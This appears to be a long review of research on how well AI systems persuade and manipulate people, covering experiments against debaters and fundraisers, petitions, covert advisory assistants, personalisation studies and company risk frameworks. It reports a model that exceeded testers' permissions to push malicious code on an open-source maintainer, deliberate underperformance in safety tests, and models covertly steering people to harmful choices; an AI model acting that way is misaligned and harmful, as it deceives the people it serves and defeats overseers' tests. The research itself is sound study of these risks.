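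In MakeMePay, another of OpenAI's games, one model plays a con artist and the other a target who has $100 to keep or give away. Testers can measure how often the con artist gets paid or how much money it takes, and different models can score highest on each measure. In OpenAI's tests in early 2025, GPT-4.5 got paid most often because it asked for only two or three dollars, while another OpenAI system took more money in total.

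The target in this game is an AI model, which doesn't need the money and won't regret losing it. It may be too easy to persuade because it was trained to be agreeable, or too hard because its training data included thousands of descriptions of scams. Nobody knows how well success against such a target predicts success with people.

A developer can make the target more realistic by telling a model to play a member of the public. Akbulut and colleagues created simulated people who knew either a lot or a little about the topic and were either trusting or resistant. This produced many conversations quickly, but it changed how the persuading model behaved. When instructed to manipulate, the model used manipulative tactics in 64.5 per cent of its messages to simulated people and only 30.3 per cent of its messages to real ones. Akbulut and colleagues were right not to use the simulated people to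 measure whether the tactics worked, because a model writing that its character has changed its mind does not show that a real person would.

### Efficacy and propensity

Efficacy is how well a system's attempts to influence people work, and propensity is how often it makes manipulative attempts. A system must have some of both to be dangerous. Suppose one model tries to manipulate people in 30 per cent of its conversations and succeeds in 1 per cent of those attempts, while another tries in only 2 per cent but succeeds in 20 per cent of them. The first manipulates 3 people in every 1,000 conversations and the second manipulates 4, although the second would look much better behaved to someone reading the transcripts.

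Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. For propensity, they used another language model to check each message in the public policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency, and making someone doubt their own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of messages when the researchers instructed Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

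More than tripling the amount of manipulation made little difference to the outcome. Among people who started on the other side of the policy question, 49 per cent switched under the first set of instructions and 46 per cent under the second, a gap that could be due to chance. Health was an exception, with 55 per cent switching under the manipulative instructions and 41 per cent without them, though the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations.

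People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. Appeals to fear may backfire, or the model may appeal to fear only after someone has resisted persuasion. Researchers would have to assign the tactics at random to separate these explanations.

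Counting tactics is uncertain. The judge agreed with outside experts 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but with ordinary human raters only 57 per cent of the time on a set of harder cases. The experts and the ordinary raters did not agree with each other either. This is partly because the concepts are vague. One reader may see a message about the dangers of smoking as an honest warning, while another sees it as fearmongering.

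A model's propensity to persuade also depends on what someone asks it to do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even without a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards). The test measures only willingness, so a high compliance rate doesn't show that a model is persuasive.

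The most worrying propensity is to manipulate people without being asked to. AISI describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what the testers had allowed and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. One incident can't show how common this is, but a test in which researchers tell the model to persuade could not have uncovered it.

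### Why small effects need very large experiments

Researchers can measure a chatbot's effect against a control group fairly easily. Measuring what a personal profile adds is much harder, because both groups talk to a persuasive chatbot and the difference researchers are looking for is small.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²

Here *δ* is the difference to be detected and *σ* is the standard deviation of people's ratings. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold, which gives a false alarm 1 time in 20 when there is no real difference. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80 per cent power, which means the experiment would detect a real difference of size *δ* 80 times in 100.

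A plausible standard deviation for opinions on a 100-point scale is 25 points. If personalisation adds 0.4 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 625 ÷ 0.16, or about 61,000 people per group. Two groups would need more than 120,000 people, which is more than took part in all of AISI's studies of human influence combined.

| Difference to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 |
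| 5 points | 392 |
| 2 points | about 2,450 |
| 1 point | about 9,800 |
| 0.4 points | about 61,000 |

Halving the difference *δ* quadruples the number of people needed, because *δ* is squared. Researchers can reduce this number by adjusting for each person's first rating, which predicts much of the second. If the correlation between the two ratings is 0.8, the requirement falls by 64 per cent, to about 22,000 per group, which is still far more than most studies recruit.

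Dalmiere and colleagues based their sample size on a much larger expected effect. Salvi and colleagues had earlier found that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81 per cent. Dalmiere and colleagues converted this to a difference of 0.33 standard deviations, or about 8 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. Assuming an effect of that size, they needed only about 146 people per group, even with a stricter power of 95 per cent.

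The study's final sample was 835 participants in five groups. GPT-4 texts tailored to each reader changed attitudes no more than the neutral text did. However, with about 167 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or 5 points on the same scale. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still quite possible.

Small studies can also exaggerate the benefit of personalisation. Suppose the true benefit is 0.4 points and a study has 500 people per group. A difference must reach about 3.1 points to be statistically significant, so any significant benefit the study finds will be roughly eight times the true benefit or more. If journals prefer positive results, readers will mostly see the exaggerated ones. When studies of personalisation seem to contradict each other, it is worth checking their sample sizes before looking for other explanations.

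### How AI companies use the results

In September 2025, Google added "harmful manipulation" to the severe risks it tracks, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for this risk. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

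The threshold is well short of arbitrary influence. A model could cross it without being able to control a specific person, as long as it influenced enough people strongly enough. The definition doesn't quantify "substantially", and Google labels it exploratory because the research is still early.

Google sets an alert level below the threshold to give early warning. A model that reaches the alert level gets a closer assessment. Google may then add safeguards, or raise the alert level if it decides the model is still far from the threshold. Google can still sell a model that reaches the threshold if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model because it believes that harm from manipulation would develop fairly slowly and that society could defend itself.

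Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how Google uses test results to decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold. In an experiment with 610 people in the UK, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than a set of cards did on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. Google bases its decision mainly on efficacy, because the threshold concerns what someone could do with a model if they wanted to misuse it. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not come near the alert level, and released it.

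The finding of no significant gain doesn't rule out a small one. In Google's figures, 421 people talked to a chatbot that had been instructed to manipulate them. Even if that many people had talked to each of the two models, the experiment would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, assuming the same standard deviation of 25. It could easily have missed a gain of 2 points. Gains that small could add up over several generations of models, which is a reason to compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous one.

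Google's account is also in some tension with Kowal and colleagues' finding that the same model would attempt almost any persuasion. Outside testers working for Google sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. The two groups probably asked for different things and counted harm differently. A company that bases release decisions mainly on how well a model persuades could release one that very readily attempts persuasion, on the grounds that it isn't persuasive enough to matter.

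Persuasion was one of four categories OpenAI tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. The most serious level in that category described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

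This approach has the advantage of looking at real use, where a campaign's reach and motives matter as much as the model's skill. But investigations can begin only after someone has misused the model, and a covert campaign may go unnoticed. The revised framework tracks only severe harms that are measurable and either sudden or irreversible. Google has kept its manipulation threshold, although it also expects manipulation to cause harm slowly.

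Companies have no common standard for measuring persuasion and manipulation. Google runs experiments on people, while xAI still relies on a game that OpenAI designed for a category OpenAI no longer tracks. Testers also cannot assume that a model always performs as well as it can. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance in its tests for chemical and biological weapons, and a model could do the same in a persuasion test.

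### What researchers can't ethically test

The experiments provide the least evidence about the acts people fear most, because researchers can't try to talk someone out of their savings, or into hurting a relative, to see how often it works. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and small sums. An ethics committee supervised the work, and every participant had to watch a video explaining the deception and pass a quiz on it before leaving.

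The Zurich experiment tested lies on people who cared about the subject and had not agreed to take part. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch calls the experiment unethical but argues that this made it more realistic, because anyone using AI for serious manipulation would also behave unethically.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using simulated people, who can't be hurt but may not react as real people would. They can also try to change deeply held beliefs in a beneficial direction, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. Their study showed that an AI system can shift a belief that matters to someone, but the evidence supported the system's arguments, and persuading a person to give up a false belief may be much easier than persuading them to adopt one.

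According to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, including conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. It also plans to test audio, video and images, and models that can take actions. For now, any estimate of how often an AI system could lead someone to make a ruinous decision has to extrapolate from survey answers and bonuses of a few pounds.

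## How far AI can move a stranger

The simplest test of an AI persuader is a single text conversation with someone it has never dealt with. The AI has only a few minutes of the person's attention, so it must rely on its own skill and whatever the person says in the chat. Until about 2025, AI systems did roughly as well as people in these conversations. Newer systems running at full speed have beaten every group of people that researchers have tested against them, although the changes in opinion are moderate and mostly wear off within months.

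### Where earlier models stood

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI systems directly with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and used models from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. The AI system had personal information about its targets in only one of the twelve comparisons in these studies.

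On average, the AI systems did better than the humans by 0.02 standard deviations, effectively a tie. That is half a point on a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25. The margin of error runs from about 1.2 points in the humans' favour to 2.3 points in the AI systems' favour.

The individual results varied far more than chance would explain. Most of the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and several used GPT-3, which was already old. Hölbling and colleagues tried to estimate how much the model, the format and the topic each mattered. In their combined analysis, conversations gave AI systems a clear advantage over single messages, but it also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that the analysis may fit the data too closely, since it estimates the effects of several factors from only twelve results.

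Tadepalli thinks the mix of old models and one-off messages explains why the average was a tie and why newer models have done better in live conversation. That is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the newer experiments.

### AI systems against champion debaters

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled humans. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets. Three measured political opinions and the fourth measured donations.

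The opinion experiments followed the standard design, in which participants discussed a UK policy proposal by text for about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed them to lead with information, the strategy that had worked best in the UK AI Security Institute's earlier experiments on 19 models.

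The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 |
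| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours of training with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | An instruction to lead with information | About 13 |

The human experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to AI. The debaters included four world champions, and they picked the ten policy proposals by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. They still finished 4.6 points behind the AI systems.

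Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of individual people who were as persuasive as the AI systems. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average in the same experiments. The method behind that estimate pulls each person's score towards the group average, because a score based on a few conversations is unreliable. Without that correction, 3 of the 318 scores were significantly above the AI average, while chance alone would have produced about 16. But the members of the public had only about eight conversations each, too few to measure any one person's talent well.

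The AI systems' lead was largest among people who initially opposed the proposal. It was 8.7 points for a person at the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 points for one at the 75th. Part of this difference may arise because supporters have less room to move up the scale. Still, the AI systems did more than strengthen the views of people who already agreed.

After losing, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI, read the instructions it had been following, and see which of their own conversations had worked. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but they improved by only 1 point, which could be chance. The AI systems' lead over the debaters was 6.0 points in the first experiment and 4.1 points after the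 coaching. (The 4.6 points above comes from pooling all three opinion experiments.)

### Why quantity of information matters

The coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds before replying and kept their messages to about 55 words. Under these limits, the AI systems' 4.1-point lead over the debaters fell to an estimated zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

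So speed and length explain the AI systems' lead over the very best humans, but not all of the systems' skill. A system slowed to human speed still matched champion debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. Such a system would be well ahead of most people who argue online.

According to the researchers, AI systems with more room to write are more persuasive because they can make more factual claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of persuaders, both human and AI, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Participants' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. When the AI systems were slower and briefer, ratings for strength of argument and for how much participants had learned each fell by about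 12 points, while ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much.

On a logarithmic scale, each doubling in the number of claims adds roughly the same amount of persuasion. Cutting the claims from 37 to 12, a little more than one and a half halvings, made the AI systems 4.2 points less persuasive, or about 2.6 points per halving. If the pattern continued upwards, a system would need 74 claims to gain another 2.6 points and 148 to gain 2.6 more, but people would stop reading long before that.

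However, the number of claims can't be the full explanation. Judging by the size of their improvement, the coached debaters made only about 4 or 5 checkable claims per conversation. The slowed AI systems made about 12 in messages of similar length and did no better, although at 2.6 points per doubling in the number of claims, they should have led by more than 3 points. The debaters apparently got more out of each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or explaining them more fully. The experiment also changed speed and length together, which reduced the number of claims, so it can't separate the effect of the claims from that of everything else in a longer message.

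It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possibilities but can't tell them apart with their data. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

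The value of personal data depends on which of these possibilities is right. Suppose, for illustration, that each argument has a 5 per cent chance of winning a particular person over. A persuader who makes 12 arguments has a 46 per cent chance of including at least one that works, and a persuader who makes 37 has an 85 per cent chance. A profile that identified the right argument in advance would mostly save time. If people are just impressed by a long list, the persuader doesn't need to know which argument suits whom.

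Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people were poor at telling them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether the other person felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a new claim arrives about every 23 seconds, which is too fast for most people to check. Arguing this way may leave people better informed if the claims are accurate, but a system can use the same method with false claims.

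The text format also slowed the humans more than the machines. The debaters' replies averaged about 34 words a minute, and people talk several times faster. To prevent cheating, the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A debater could make many more points in 14 minutes by speaking, so the gap might be smaller in a spoken conversation, unless the AI system could speak too.

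### Donations, and what was left months later

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment used a task that should have favoured the professionals. Appco UK, a fundraising firm, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 held text conversations with people, trying to persuade them to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

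The canvassers raised 6.6p more per person than an unrelated chat did, and Claude raised 21.3p more. Claude's effect was therefore slightly more than three times the canvassers', although the paper's original summary describes it as nearly three times. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is much more certain. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more.

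The firm's record supports Linch's objection that donations of a fraction of a pound are a poor guide to larger ones. Its donors to Save the Children gave an average of about £36, so a canvasser's usual job is to persuade people to give a substantial amount of their own money, which the experiment didn't test. The objection doesn't undermine the comparison, since both sides asked for a share of the same £1.

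Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the stakes were low and that results may differ for large or recurring donations. They ran the experiment mainly to find out whether the AI systems' advantage extended from opinions to actions, and for this small action it did.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among 2,782 people from the opinion experiments, most of whom had talked to a persuader about ten months earlier, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of the bonus these participants gave away.

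Politeness to the researchers probably doesn't explain the 1.9 points that remained. But one conversation with an AI system is only slightly better than one with a person at producing a lasting change.

### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions, an act that leaves a public trace. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in total, an AI system spent about seven minutes talking to each participant about one of several petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the AI systems to get people to sign without revealing this aim. To sign, participants had to go to a separate web page, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

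The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026), compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, a news report on AISI's review, Faisal (2026) writes that the share rose from about 21 per cent to about 40 per cent across all 14,779 people, but those figures match only the second experiment.

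The increase between the two experiments may partly reflect better models. Both used one of the same strategies, giving facts about the issue, which raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second. But some of the petitions had also changed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Presenting facts about the issue was the best or nearly the best way to change opinions, but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI system mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Across the strategies and models, those that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all eight strategies raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, leaving little variation in signing for opinion change to predict. Quantity of information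 therefore explains changes in opinion well, but there is no good evidence that it explains actions.

The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but they increased signing mainly among those who did. Most of the extra signatures therefore came from people who agreed with the cause but had not yet acted on it, which is a short distance in the terms used earlier. A campaign would welcome this result, but it doesn't show that AI systems can get people to act against their convictions.

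The first experiment also partly answers the complaint about tiny donations. Participants received a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4 and could give some of it to the organisation behind the petition. The conversations raised donations by 8p on average and by 12p among people who received £2 or £4, so the effect did not disappear with larger sums. But £4 is still much less than an ordinary charitable gift or a person's savings.

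### Advice with a hidden aim

People in these experiments were discussing politics or charity with someone who was plainly arguing for something. People may be easier to influence when they have asked for advice. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people choosing between products switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either of the two manipulative assistants, far more often than with the neutral one.

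The pattern was similar for personal problems, though the rates were lower. The harmful options here were bad ways of coping, such as blaming oneself or avoiding the problem. People switched to one of them in about 42 per cent of cases with a manipulative assistant and 13 per cent with the neutral one. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust a machine's judgement more about products and rely on their own intuition about relationships.

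The manipulative assistants also deprived people of good advice. In the financial scenarios, the neutral assistant led people to switch to the best option in 32 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for the manipulative assistants.

The assistant with psychological tactics to draw on seldom invented facts or created false urgency, and relied far more on being pleasant. The tactics added little to its influence but made people more suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 29 per cent of the people who talked to this assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13 per cent of those who talked to the assistant with only the hidden aim. The researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives, so more people may have noticed something without mentioning it.

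These effects are much larger than those on political opinions, likely for several reasons. The participants had formed their preferences minutes earlier, about products that did not exist. They had no money to lose, and they had come for help, so they had little reason to resist. Each group had only about 39 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Sabour and colleagues screened out people with physical or mental health conditions that might make the experiment distressing. The results therefore don't show how people in a real crisis would respond.

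### What a persuader can do without a profile

An AI system does not need a profile of someone to influence them in trivial ways, such as changing how they rate a policy, getting them to sign a petition they already sympathise with, or persuading them to give up a few pence of a bonus. It also does not need one for the slightly harder task of moving people some way towards a political position they initially opposed. It does both better than skilled humans working under the same conditions. Tadepalli and Simon doubt that this ability gives AI much influence outside experiments, where nobody pays people to stay in the conversation.

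None of these experiments shows that an AI system with no profile of a stranger can change that person in a way that lasts or requires sacrifice. On the five-level forum scale, the AI systems rank above an ordinary human at changing opinions by text but far below a charismatic leader, because only about 2 points of opinion change remained ten months after these conversations.

AI persuasion is also unreliable. If the petition figures of about 21 and 40 per cent are right, out of every 100 people, 21 would have signed anyway, about 19 signed because of the conversation, and 60 did not sign. The AI system therefore persuaded about one in four of those who would not otherwise have signed. That rate is excellent for a campaign that can talk to thousands of people, but poor for an attempt to persuade one particular person, especially when the act takes a minute and is free. If knowing more about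 people makes a large difference, an AI system with that knowledge should be able to persuade many of the other 60.

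## What a profile of the person adds

In experiments so far, giving an AI system a profile of its target, with details such as age, politics or reasons for holding an opinion, has made it only slightly more persuasive. In the largest study, conversations without a profile moved people by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and adding a profile increased this by 0.43 points. But researchers have mostly tested a few basic personal facts in conversations about politics, and more intimate data could have a larger effect.

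### Targeted adverts

Advertisers and political campaigns tailored messages to people long before chatbots could. Fear of this practice, known as microtargeting, grew after reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used it on voters in Britain's EU referendum and the US presidential election in 2016. In 2017, Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues reported that Facebook adverts matched to people's personalities led to up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT could write personality-matched messages.

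In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested political adverts matched to readers' personalities. They estimated that removing a typical mismatch between advert and personality would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that targeted adverts kept their advantage even with pop-up warnings about the targeting.

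Simchon and colleagues counted people as persuaded if they rated an advert's persuasiveness above the midpoint of a five-point scale, whether or not they changed their minds. Comparing matched adverts with mismatched ones can also make a profile look more useful than it is. For example, if matched and untargeted adverts each moved people by 5 points and mismatched ones by 3 (invented figures), the comparison would show a 2-point gain from matching, even though a campaign that ignored personality would have done just as well.

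A fairer test compares the tailored message with a good untargeted one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran this test with GPT-4 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Messages tailored to people's political and demographic traits persuaded them, but no more than the best untargeted message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no evidence that microtargeted messages did better than a single generic one.

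### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

One of the best-known results in favour of personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). They ran 600 short debates with 900 people in the US. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. A computer assigned each person a side, regardless of what they believed.

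In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% interval |
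|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2 per cent is an increase in odds, not in the share of people persuaded. Odds of 1.812 to 1 are the same as a probability of 1.812 ÷ 2.812, so when the two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time.

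The 81.2 per cent compares an AI system that had personal data with a human who had none, so it combines two differences. Dalmiere and colleagues treated it as the effect of personalisation when they planned the size of their own experiment. To isolate the effect of the data, we have to compare GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, an increase of 49 per cent.

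The original article reported this smaller difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) gives the correct result as an increase of 48.7 per cent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. If the facts had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100. The researchers now advise caution in crediting the advantage to personalisation, since some or all of it may come from GPT-4's general ability.

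It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the facts. Its arguments with and without them were very similar in length, tone and use of logic. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues with different people, but they have not shown this.

### The largest test of personalisation

A far larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2025. This "levers study" reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute in which 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The persuasive conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, and participants rated their opinions from 0 to 100.

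Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data:

- **Instructions.** The researchers gave the model the person's initial rating of the issue and a short explanation of it in the person's own words.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained models further on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from earlier experiments. About half of these came with personal data, which included the rating and explanation as well as nine more items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how important the issue was to the person.
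- **Reward modelling.** They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one, sometimes with access to all the same personal data.

Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points across all the methods (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64). The effect is probably real, but it makes a conversation only about 5 per cent more persuasive. The average combines 11 estimates for different models and methods. Four were close to zero or negative, and the largest was 0.94 points. The two highest came from open-source models, with the reward model using personal data to choose their replies. Personal data may be more useful for choosing between replies than for writing them, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

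The study's headline figures are that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and prompting by up to 27 per cent. The 51 per cent matches the result for one small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points when a reward model chose its replies. The 27 per cent is the gain from telling a model to use facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, over simply telling it to be persuasive, which moved them by 8.3.

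These figures are the best results for post-training and prompting, while the 0.43 points for personalisation is an average over every kind. Reward modelling added only 0.63 points on average to the leading commercial models, not much more than personalisation did. But developers' own post-training made a much bigger difference. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, even though they were about the same size. Someone who wanted a more persuasive chatbot would gain more from choosing the right model and telling it to use facts than from buying data about voters.

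### Why the two results looked so different

Salvi and colleagues' corrected result is compatible with the levers study's. By a standard conversion, a 48.7 per cent increase in the odds is about 0.22 standard deviations, or 5.5 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The interval runs from about −0.4 to 11 points, which includes the levers study's estimate of 0.43.

Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4. By the sample-size formula given earlier, groups of 150 have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. The researchers improved on this by adjusting for people's initial opinions, but the experiment still had almost no chance of detecting a gain of half a point. It could rule out a large disadvantage from personalisation but couldn't distinguish a tiny benefit from a large one.

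The kind of data doesn't explain why the estimate was higher in the smaller study. In that study, Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 six demographic facts, while the models in the levers study often had the person's opinion on the issue and the reasons for it. If more relevant data made a large difference, the effect should have been bigger in the levers study.

The format may explain part of the gap. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages of the debate, which left room for few arguments and made the choice among them matter more. The models in the levers study could make several arguments and respond to what people said, so picking the right argument in advance mattered less. But format can't explain all of the gap, because Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring even with single messages.

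The debates also made people harder to persuade, because participants had to write arguments for their assigned side. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to end up agreeing more with that side. Overcoming this tendency may require different skills from persuading someone in an ordinary chat. But with only 150 debates per version, chance alone may explain the results.

### When the profile is wrong

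Real profiles contain mistakes. A data broker may have mixed up two people with the same name, or a teenager may have used a parent's account. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested what happens when a persuader relies on a profile that doesn't fit the person.

In two experiments, with 658 and 642 people in the US, each participant read six short social media posts asking for donations to six cancer charities. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide some or all of it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts, and people wrote the other three. Each set of three included one generic post, one written for readers of the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one written for roughly the opposite kind of reader. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young, non-religious,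 left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, posts tailored to a correct profile raised no more in donations than generic posts, and posts tailored to a false profile raised less. In the second, correctly tailored posts raised more than generic ones, each receiving an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus compared with 11.1 per cent. Falsely tailored posts received 11.0 per cent, about the same as generic posts.

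The gain from a correct profile in the second experiment was tiny, about a quarter of a cent per post. All six posts also drew on the same 10 cents, so the result shows which appeals people preferred, but not whether tailoring would make them give more overall.

The penalty for a false profile was more consistent in people's ratings of the posts written by AI. In the second experiment, participants rated how persuasive these posts were on a scale from 1 to 7. Correctly tailored posts scored about the same as generic ones (4.93 and 4.94), while falsely tailored posts scored 4.55, which was 0.39 points below the generic posts. The first experiment had the same pattern.

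Whether a profile is worth using therefore depends on how often it is right. If it is correct with probability *p*, a correct profile gains *g*, and a false one loses *l*, then

average benefit = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

Using a profile helps on average only if *p*, the probability that it is correct, is greater than *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the persuasion gained from a correct profile and *l* is the persuasion lost from a false one. If the loss equals the gain, the persuader needs to be right more than half the time. If the loss is three times the gain, that rises to more than three-quarters of the time. The false profiles in these experiments were a severe test because they got nearly everything about the reader wrong. A real profile is more likely to have one or two errors, and those may do little harm.

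The experiments also suggest that tailoring helps weaker writers more. In both, people reacted more favourably to human-written posts that were tailored to them. In the second, the average reaction rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on a scale where a dislike counted as −1 and a like as +1. Tailoring made no clear difference for posts written by GPT-4.5, and even the generic ones scored 0.65. A profile may add less when a generic message already appeals to most people, but this explanation is tentative because the donations don't show the same pattern.

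### The covert test on Reddit

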